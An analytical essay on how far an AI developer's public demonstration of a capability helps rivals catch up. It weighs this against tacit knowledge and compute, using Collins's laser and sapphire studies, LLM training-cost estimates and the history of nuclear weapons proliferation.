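# Tacit knowledge and compute as limits on the AI demonstration effect

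## What a demonstration tells a rival, and what it leaves out

When one AI developer shows that a machine can do something new, its rivals learn at least that the effort can succeed. The demonstration effect is the help they get from knowing this, apart from any information about how the developer did it. It affects how long a leading laboratory can stay ahead, and whether secrecy about methods slows the spread of a dangerous capability. If this knowledge is most of what rivals need, a laboratory gives up its lead when it shows its results, even if it keeps its code secret. Sceptics think the knowledge helps much less than that, because rivals also need skills that they may be able to learn only from people who have them, as well as data and computing power that few can afford.

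### The claim at full strength

The argument is older than the AI industry, and its boldest version concerns the atomic bomb. In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener compared scientists to codebreakers in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The most important thing a codebreaker can know is that a message is not gibberish, since people who guard codes sometimes mix in meaningless strings to waste an enemy's time. Scientists face the same uncertainty about whether a problem has an answer, and Wiener thought that knowing it does takes them about halfway to solving it. He called the mere existence of atomic explosives "the largest single item of information" that anyone could give away about them. He expected scientists anywhere in the world to repeat the work within a few years, and he mocked the American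 faith in a special national "know-how".

The half is a figure of speech, since Wiener measured nothing. His forecast also assumed that many countries already had able scientists and adequate laboratories. His argument gives no reason to expect a quick copy in countries without them.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from an idea hazard, where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes it likelier that someone will try to copy it and succeed. He limits the first claim to developers who are already prepared, and the second to some cases. Bostrom also describes an attention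 hazard, where pointing to an idea that is already public helps an adversary who faces a vast number of avenues and does not know which to search. A demonstration also directs a rival's attention in this way.

Learning that something is possible can be enough to justify an attempt by a strong rival but not by a weak one. Suppose an attempt costs $100 million and success is worth $500 million. Let *p* be the probability that success is possible with present methods, and *q* the probability that a particular rival would succeed if it is. The rival should try when *p* × *q* × $500 million is more than $100 million. With *p* at 0.25 and *q* at 0.6, the expected return is $75 million, so the rival stays out. A demonstration raises *p* to 1 and the expected return to $300 million, so the rival goes in. For a weaker rival with *q* at 0.1, the demonstration raises the expected return from $12.5 million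 to only $50 million, so it should still stay out.

Knowing that a goal can be reached also helps a team persist, because the team treats a failure as its own mistake rather than as a sign that the goal is out of reach. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly built helium–neon lasers as staff projects. The physicist said that getting one started took so much patience that nobody would have believed in it without already knowing it could work, but that "once you know it will go you can do it".

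### Knowledge that does not travel with the news

The sceptical reply is about *q*. Knowing that something is possible does not give anyone the skill to do it, and much of that skill may be hard to acquire.

A rival lacks some explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy as papers, diagrams or code, and some tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) by remarking that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if her theory of it is wrong. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but still have to learn at the bedside how to recognise it. Polanyi allowed that an observer can sometimes recover part of such a skill, for instance by filming and analysing the movements, but the learner must still find the knack of putting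 the parts together.

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has written down and that people learn by practice or personal contact. Some of it perhaps can't be written down, but some is easy to write down once someone has worked it out. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, but whose machines kept flying apart. The technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they learned by trial and error that the technicians needed to wear gloves.

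Companies also withhold some knowledge that they have written down or could write down, such as their recipes for filtering training data. This unpublished explicit knowledge is often mistaken for tacit knowledge, because in both cases a rival reads the paper, tries the method and fails. But a rival can get a whole recipe from one stolen file, while to gain a tacit skill it usually has to bring in someone who has it or develop it again through practice.

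### The laser and the sapphire

Most of the evidence that sceptics cite for tacit knowledge in science goes back to two studies by Collins. The earlier one, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, from its Canadian inventors to laboratories in Britain. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the device early in 1968, although others had said the principle could not possibly work. The laboratory kept it classified for two years. Most British scientists heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June.

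In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the news, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it. He interviewed members of all seven, and later of the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging staff. Collins mapped the main transfers of information, and four of the twelve links involved someone moving for a longer stay. Even a well-informed contact was not always enough. Scientists twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

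The laser is a useful case because money was hardly an obstacle. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a laser laboratory would already own most of it. Somebody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. People were held up because they did not know which details mattered, and often the source laboratory did not know either. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

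But the study does not show that all the missing knowledge was tacit. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and several withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. So some of what the visitors came for was explicit knowledge that had not been published. Collins also noted that one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser, so he did not rule out reinvention. The announcement itself clearly had an effect. Experts had thought the device impossible, but a year and a half later seven laboratories in one country had built one or were working on it.

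Measurements of sapphire took far longer to repeat. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals at room temperature have a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q measures how slowly a vibration dies away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. The figure mattered to physicists who wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

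The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still failed. The group then worked alone for three weeks, tried twenty ways of hanging the crystal, and reached a Q of about 20 million. The Russian then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was a poor one. He came back in 1999 with another, and in mid-June, after a week and some ninety hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

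They had learned some small tricks: using a very short suspension, replacing steel wire with fine Chinese silk, and coating the thread with a film of grease, which the Russian did by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. A book by the Russian group had already mentioned pork fat, but no book could specify how much to use, and the experimenters judged it by eye. They also learned what they called patience, which meant continuing after several runs had given the same disappointing result.

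The first kind of knowledge that Collins lists as passing between the two groups is "concealed knowledge", meaning tricks of the trade that people withhold or that journals have no room for. He counts it as tacit because a visit reveals it. By the definitions above, it is unpublished explicit knowledge, and the difference matters when using his result to predict how fast AI know-how spreads.

Collins attributes only some of the twenty-year delay to tacit knowledge, so the delay isn't a clean measure of how long it takes to acquire a skill either. Western physicists did not quite believe the Russian figure, and some suspected that the Moscow crystals were special. They had a report but not a demonstration that everyone trusted. Once the Glasgow group had watched the Russians work, they trusted the result enough to continue through months of failure. This part of the story supports Wiener's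 view. So does a brief remark near the end of the paper that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using a tungsten wire.

### What it takes to train a language model

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, usually many billions of numbers that start out random. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage that a person wrote. The software then computes a penalty of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats the process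 on more text. Afterwards, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with a reward for success.

Anyone can estimate the compute, or computing power, that training requires. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the software calculates the corrections. Training compute is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, or FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 47 years, and a thousand such chips would take about seventeen days.

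Data matters because a model becomes good at predicting whatever its developers train it on. The raw web is full of duplicates, spam and machine-generated filler, so developers put much work into deciding what to throw out and in what proportions to mix the rest. They can write down the results, but they often keep them secret.

Engineering turns the chips and the text into a model. A thousand chips have to exchange results constantly without waiting for one another, and some will break during the run. The penalty may suddenly shoot up halfway through, and someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier save or change a setting. If poor software halves each chip's useful work, the seventeen days become thirty-five. Much of the solution is explicit because it is written in code. Judging which small experiment to trust before spending the budget on a large one is closer to the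 tacit skill of Polanyi's cyclist.

Collins's findings apply only partly to AI. Code is easier to copy than a thread with the right amount of grease on it, so the tacit share of the knowledge may well be smaller. But trial and error was cheap for the laser builders, while a failed full-scale training run can cost millions of dollars. A developer short of compute can test fewer guesses, so it also learns more slowly.

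### Three parts of a delay

The time a rival takes to match a result includes deciding to try, getting the resources, and solving the engineering problems. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a similar list for nuclear weapons. Besides the will to build them, a state needs fissile material, money, specialists, computing power, and institutions able to run a very large project.

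A demonstration alone helps scientists and funders decide faster, but it doesn't provide the chips. In a conversation recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman recalled that after GPT-3, its 2020 language model, the company realised it needed far more money to keep scaling, and that billion-dollar models are hard to build as a pure science experiment. A rival with the same ambition faces similar costs.

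A demonstration narrows the engineering search. If the successful system is visibly a large language model, rivals don't need to spend a year on some other design. They may also learn roughly how hard the job is, a point that even the sceptics Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi grant in their study of nuclear weapons, a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. But they don't learn from the announcement which of the many technical details matter.

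How much time this saves depends on how much deciding, engineering and getting chips overlap. If a rival must wait for its chips before it can start the engineering, the delay is the sum of all three, and each week cut from the engineering shortens the delay by a week. If it can do the engineering on small models while the chips are on order, the delay is closer to the time spent deciding plus the longer of the other two. In that case, a rival that waits eighteen months for a data centre gains nothing from finishing its engineering in nine months instead of twelve.

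### What would count as evidence

The sceptic's best evidence would be a developer that tried, with enough compute and the published papers, and still fell well short or took years. It would also support the sceptic if most of the developers that succeeded had hired people from the original laboratory, as with the lasers. A developer would be evidence against the sceptic if it began only after the announcement, employed nobody from the original team, had no detailed publication to follow, and reached the same level within months.

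If a rival lacks chips, that is evidence that compute limits the demonstration effect, but it shows nothing about tacit knowledge. Sceptics often treat the two limits as one, though a case can support one without supporting the other. A rival that was already close when the announcement came, like the British and French laser builders, owes little to either the demonstration or personal contact. Replication is a deliberate attempt to reproduce a particular earlier result, while matching is reaching the same level of capability by any route. A failed replication therefore leaves open whether the rival could have matched the capability sooner with another design.

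AI demonstrations also seldom reveal only that a result is possible. The developer usually publishes something or sells access to the model, so a fast follower may have benefited from explicit knowledge or from the product itself. Lists of how long matching took also omit laboratories that tried and quietly gave up, so they overrepresent fast followers.

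## Copying the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1991

After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb worked. Wiener expected scientists anywhere to be able to build one within a few years, and several countries did. But every later programme seems to have taken longer than the wartime Manhattan Project, even though two of them started with a description of the American bomb and tried to copy it.

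The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) give the sceptic's explanation in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Copying a document is far easier than writing it, but they saw no general reason why redeveloping a skill without a teacher should be easier than developing it the first time. If they were right, a country with only documents should find building a bomb about as hard as the Americans did. Its bomb should also differ slightly from the American one, because its engineers will have filled the gaps in the documents in their own way. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with good drawings and the nuclear material should have had little trouble.

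They looked for evidence in the history of the first bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and their interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the weapons laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, but the designers could still describe how they did their work.

### A laboratory planned for forty-three people

The United States set up the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 to design the bomb, while much larger plants elsewhere produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. The physics was already largely worked out. In April 1943 the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that contained the basic idea of the weapon. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought producing the material was the only real difficulty.

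The laboratory's planners made the same mistake. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned for a staff of forty-three: twelve experimentalists with fourteen assistants, six theorists with six assistants, and five secretaries. Oppenheimer added only a little to this plan. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

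Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site. Much of the rest came from practical jobs the physicists had expected to be simple. They had thought they could buy one major component from the military, but nobody made anything that met their requirements, so they designed and tested it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists for their skill at handling tiny samples. In the first half of 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the small quantities they had studied. In July they abandoned one of their main designs, and Oppenheimer's colleagues had to talk him out of resigning.

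The alternative design took the team into a branch of physics that few of them knew well, and their early work on it was too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, came to help and supplied most of the simple physical intuitions they lacked. By the end of the war, the laboratory had changed from something like a university physics department into a large organisation that gave each new recruit a narrow task.

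This history shows that textbook physics was not enough to build a bomb. It is weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. Somebody had to measure how reactor plutonium behaved, but anyone could then write down the result in a sentence. Taylor's feel for the subject is a better example of tacit knowledge, because his colleagues got it by talking to him. Los Alamos needed both, but a spy could have passed on the measurement far more easily than the intuition.

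### What the designers could not write down

By the late 1980s, American weapons designers had spent four decades trying to make their knowledge explicit. They simulated explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, run on some of the fastest computers in the world. An outsider might expect a new designer to learn the job from these programs and the manuals.

The designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that this was impossible. Every program was an approximation, and the designers were satisfied if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of the prediction. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. They therefore had to judge which parts of a result to trust and whether a small change in a component mattered. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

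A new designer who already knew the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Newcomers learned by working with senior designers, who also reviewed their results. One interviewee thought that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

The factories depended on unwritten knowledge too. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, a designer had to decide whether the damage would affect the weapon. At Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, designers dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. Laboratory staff acknowledged in a 1987 report to Congress that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", even in the factories that had made the weapons before. Workers learned to fill the gaps in the specifications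 themselves.

Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and stressing the need for experience helped their case. But neither the minority who supported a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that judgement mattered, although the specialists had the most to gain from saying that a program could do the job.

The interviews are good evidence that tacit knowledge existed and took years to acquire. They can't show how much of it a beginner would need for a first, simple bomb, because nearly all the designers had worked on advanced ones. What happened in other countries is better evidence on that question.

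### How long the other countries took

The table gives the dates MacKenzie and Spinardi collected and the number of years between them. For Israel and South Africa, the end date is when the country is thought to have had a weapon.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
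| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |
| Israel | about 1957 (uncertain) | about 1968 (uncertain) | about 11 | Unclear | Unclear |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan | about 1974 (uncertain) | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear |

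The Soviet programme comes closest to testing explicit knowledge alone. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, and nobody from the project joined the Soviet team. But Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British mission, spied for Moscow. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Fuchs handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945, before the Americans had tested the bomb. The documents reached Yuli Khariton, the leader of the Soviet design team, in the second half of that year. His team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer.

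The Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, although Stalin gave the work top priority. Khariton said that even with the documents from Fuchs, his team had to do all the same experiments. When he asked for seventy people to staff the new design laboratory, someone asked him why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number. Soviet planners had underestimated the staff required, as the American planners had, even though they had the American design. Engineering seems to have caused the most trouble. The scientists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, joined as Khariton's deputy to take charge of the engineering.

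The four years also include the time the Soviet Union, devastated by the war, took to build an industry that could make plutonium. Nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the plutonium had been available from the start, so the Soviet figure does not measure how long it takes to acquire tacit knowledge.

Britain started with an advantage over the Soviet Union because more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But they had left their written records behind under an agreement with the Americans, and a 1946 US law ended American cooperation. They therefore helped to write a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he remembered the work unusually well from reporting it to Moscow and, unlike his colleagues, had taken papers with him.

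The British hoped the manual would let them copy the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work", but they needed five years. In November 1944, planners had expected the atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people, including reactor staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

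The Los Alamos veterans helped the British project less than one might expect, because Los Alamos had divided its work so finely. The British scientists had been spread across its divisions, but even together they had not seen everything. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but they often did not know how to make the parts. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge that the Americans kept secret, so this part of the delay is not evidence of tacit knowledge. The same is true of the time the project lost because other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff, and because Britain had less to spend on producing nuclear material.

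The British did not end up with an exact copy either. William Penney, who led the project, changed the design in September 1950 because he was worried about safety, and the team changed it again the next year. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that copies would differ from the original, but the British bomb is poor support for this because the changes were deliberate. The Soviet device is a better test, and its builders described it as very close to the American one, with minor differences.

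### Livermore, China and Pakistan

Every country in the table had to produce or obtain nuclear material as well as design a weapon. Livermore only had to design one, because when it opened in September 1952 it could draw on the American stock of material. Its cleared staff could also read everything that Los Alamos had written, but only a small minority of them had designed a nuclear weapon before. The laboratory's core was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, half of them young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates.

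Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the device. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Dennis calls this an excellent example of how hard nuclear weapons are to build, because well-trained people in the same country failed even with access to the same classified documents. The case is useful, since neither secrecy nor a shortage of material can explain the failures. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first designs used materials nobody had tried. Its failures show that inexperienced designers do badly when they try something new, but the same people might have succeeded if they had copied a proven bomb.

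Relations between the two laboratories were also poor. Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Teller, who had founded Livermore, and the two groups sometimes found it hard to work together in person. So the new laboratory had all the documents but little personal contact with Los Alamos. Collins's laser builders similarly failed to build a working laser until they had spent time with people who already had one.

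China had even less contact with experienced designers. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply a prototype bomb, but never did. Soviet specialists trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplied a reactor, but the weapons designers among them told their hosts almost nothing. The Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, two of these designers left behind shredded papers, from which the Chinese recovered useful data.

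MacKenzie and Spinardi count about nine years from the start of the Chinese programme to its first test in 1964. Several hundred thousand people took part, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium and refine it. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of the political scientist Jacques Hymans's book on nuclear programmes, Hibbs (2013) reports that China succeeded after about half a decade. The two counts presumably begin at different points. Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, whom Mao left free to run the programme. China built a bomb without a design to copy and without help from anyone who had designed one, which is a strong counterexample to the idea that rivals can acquire such skills only from people who already have them.

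American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a warhead it had successfully tested in 1966. The Pakistanis reportedly still needed several years to master a central part of the design. One official compared it to a recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first attempt will succeed. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but he thinks the gift hardly sped up the programme.

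If these reports are right, Pakistan is the sceptic's best case, because it had both a proven design and some material. But the reports come from officials and journalists, and one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources doubted the story. No outsider has a reliable account of what the Pakistani engineers were doing in those years or how much of the design they had.

### Iraq, which could buy almost everything

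By the 1980s a country could buy much of what Los Alamos had to make. Computers as fast as those in the American weapons laboratories of the early 1970s were cheap and easy to get, and companies sold software that the laboratories had written. This is black-boxing, building a skill into a machine or program so that its users no longer need the skill. If black-boxing had removed the need for tacit knowledge, a rich state should have been able to buy what it needed and build a bomb quickly.

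MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test this. Iraq gave its programme high priority and plenty of money. It had a fairly large trained workforce, ample computing power, and enough spare electricity for even the most energy-intensive way of enriching uranium. Its researchers had searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained software useful for weapons work. They bought specialised equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and Japan, although some orders never arrived. After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors examined the programme in more detail than anyone had examined a secret nuclear programme before.

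Inspectors found that Iraq had not made enough material for even one bomb. Its designers had produced at least five designs, none of them final. A leading American designer judged that each was better than the one before but all were primitive. Much of the equipment was excellent, but the Iraqis still had to do a great deal of theoretical and experimental work of their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, which held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

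Iraq's nuclear programme had plenty of staff. Physics Today's *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program* (1992) estimated that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 were worth between $5 billion and $10 billion. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes an estimate that it had only 400 scientists before it expanded. If both figures are roughly right, most of the staff were new to nuclear work, and few of them can have had an experienced colleague to learn from.

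But Iraq's programme was also unlucky and badly run, so a lack of skill can't explain the whole delay. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France and may have intended as a source of plutonium. The Iraqis then had to rely on enriching uranium, which was harder. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. USC Dornsife quotes her as calling the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized". MacKenzie and Spinardi date the start of the weapons programme to the mid-1970s, which makes about fifteen years without a bomb, but on Braut-Hegghammer's account it was only ten.

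*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, in War on the Rocks, describes how Iraq's programme worked from the inside. Saddam Hussein had made the state hard to control by setting up competing agencies, and the scientists spent whole days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed his son-in-law Hussein Kamel's agency, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the scientists.

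Historians disagree about whether Kamel helped or harmed the programme. According to Hibbs's summary of Hymans's account, the scientists had slowly begun to make headway before Kamel ruined their work. He dropped the enrichment method they had been developing for another, frightened them with impossible deadlines, and bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the programme to foreign attention. By the end of the war, the new method had not yielded any enriched uranium. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was beginning to make progress after the reorganisation, partly because Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad. She believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

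The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that inspectors' estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb ranged from a few months to three or four years, because the inspectors lacked documents and the Iraqis gave inconsistent answers. Al-Noaimi, one of the Iraqi scientists, later estimated two or three years if everything had gone well, according to Fox News' *Scientist: Iraq Could Have Had Nukes by '94*.

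Iraq therefore supports a modest version of the sceptic's claim. Money, documents and imported machines did not produce a bomb in ten years, so black-boxing clearly had not made a bomb something a state could simply buy. But bombing, a harder route to fissile material, bad management and a war also held the programme back, and nobody can say how many of the ten years were lost to missing skill. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraqi scientists were acquiring that skill without a foreign team to teach them when the war stopped them. That fits Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a nuclear programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it.

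### The programmes that never finished

A table of successful programmes leaves out the many countries that tried and failed. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts at least half of the weapons projects that began after 1970 as definite failures, although nuclear equipment and knowledge had spread around the world by then. He mainly blames rulers who undermined their scientists' professionalism.

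Libya tried and failed for three decades to build a bomb before it gave up in 2003. It had too few scientists, and those it had often did not turn up for work. The government spent enormous sums on equipment, but when something broke nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other machines in their boxes for fear that the unsteady electricity supply would damage them. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s but, according to Braut-Hegghammer, produced no results. Libya's main shortage was of ordinary technical competence, which any industrial country has in abundance, and an expert from a successful bomb programme could not have made up for that alone.

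Juan Perón, who ruled Argentina after the Second World War until 1955, put his trust in Ronald Richter, an Austrian who claimed to know valuable nuclear secrets and turned out to be a fraud. A ruler who wants to hire someone with rare skills has to be able to recognise those skills, and Perón had alienated the Argentine scientists who could have advised him. Yugoslavia lost many of its scientists to the West. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered his generals to build one too, but they never did.

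In Yugoslavia, the demonstration effect prompted an attempt that the country lacked the means to complete. India's test persuaded Tito to try, but it did not give him a working organisation or bring back the scientists who had left. In terms of the earlier calculation, the news can raise a ruler's estimate of the chance that a country like his can build a bomb, while his own people's chance of success stays close to zero.

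### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's boldest conclusion was that nuclear weapons could be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common view that the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. Books and computer files can last indefinitely, but a skill disappears if the people who have it die before teaching it to anyone. If every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, the documents would survive but nobody would know how to use them well. A country that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat much of the original work.

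They compared the effect to friction. Having to rebuild lost skills would not prevent a country from rearming, but it would slow the country down and give others time to notice. Their newspaper article cites South Africa as an example of how hard it is to hide such work. South Africa's programme was small and secret, but American intelligence still followed it in reasonable detail.

They also thought that the skill might disappear by accident. A ban on testing would leave the existing weapons in place, but designers would no longer find out when their judgement was wrong. There was a small precedent in the three years from 1958, when the United States stopped testing. Some senior designers left, and the others came to trust their computer programs more. One interviewee recalled that people began to think the programs were "absolutely true". After testing resumed, an explosion showed that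 the designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons.

That took only three years, and most of the experienced designers were still there to correct the mistake. Some of their successors worried about what would happen after a permanent ban. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together twenty-two of its leading current and former staff to discuss the future. One of them feared that there would always be people willing to certify weapons that nobody had tested. Someone also suggested that, without tests, the United States should consider giving up its ability to design nuclear weapons, and the record of the meeting shows no objection.

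The claim about two generations was a forecast, since no nuclear power had gone that long without designing weapons. Even if it is correct, it concerns people who start again after everyone with experience has died. A rival trying to catch up with a living team is better off, because it can try to hire some of the team's members. Later work also treats the loss of skill as only one part of disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that a country must dismantle all of them for disarmament to last.

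## What the bomb record concedes to the demonstration effect

MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sceptics' main source on the bomb, grant much of the opposing case. They accept that other countries learn from a successful programme how hard the job is, even if they learn nothing about how to do it. They compare this to a child whose older sibling can ride a bicycle. Watching doesn't teach the child to ride, but it can keep the child from deciding after a few falls that riding is impossibly hard.

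### How the explosions changed minds

Physicists in wartime Britain and America were confident that an atomic bomb was feasible, but most of their French, German and Soviet colleagues were not. Until 1945, neither the German nor the Soviet government thought a bomb feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project until Stalin made it a top priority after Hiroshima.

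The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Soviet government had several highly placed agents inside the Manhattan Project. So it had secret reports about the bomb before August 1945, but it began an all-out effort only after the explosions. This is good evidence for the demonstration effect, though other things changed in the same months. MacKenzie and Spinardi also credit Soviet fear of the West, and the defeat of Germany presumably freed people and money for the work.

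After the war, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. Britain's test in October 1952 undermined that belief, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to a weapon. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they did not need to be highly industrialised to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the start of India's programme to about 1964, although India also had reason to fear a nuclear-armed neighbour.

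Later programmes could also try fewer things at once. The Americans had produced two nuclear materials and developed two designs because they could not be sure which would succeed. Their successors knew that both materials worked, so they could begin with one. The Soviet project concentrated on plutonium first, which saved it a great deal. But this help came partly from explicit knowledge. The US government had disclosed the two materials in the Smyth Report, its 1945 official history. A government that knew only that Hiroshima was in ruins would not have known which material to choose.

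Most of these examples concern the decision to start. They don't show that the work went quickly afterwards, and every later programme whose dates MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish took longer than the American one.

### Why slow copying proves less than it seems to

The dates of those long programmes include the time each country took to produce its nuclear material as well as the time it spent on design. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot separate the two, so the length of the programmes does not establish that tacit knowledge was the obstacle.

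General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the date of the first bomb had depended on when the plants could supply enough material. He recalled that Los Alamos was ready three days late, after more than two years of work. So even the American figure of three years largely measures how long it took to build and run the plants.

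A senator then asked Groves how long he would need to do it again if he lost every installation but kept all his knowledge and experience. Groves guessed two years if nobody interfered, compared with almost three the first time. On that estimate, everything the Americans had learned, tacit and explicit together, would save them about one year, and they would still need two years for construction and production.

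The Soviet Union took only about a year longer than the United States, and its shortage of uranium could account for much of that. According to Gordin, an organisation under Groves had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and this significantly hampered the Soviet project. Khariton's team also had to repeat American experiments, so missing knowledge slowed it to some extent. But nobody can calculate that delay by subtracting one country's total time from the other's.

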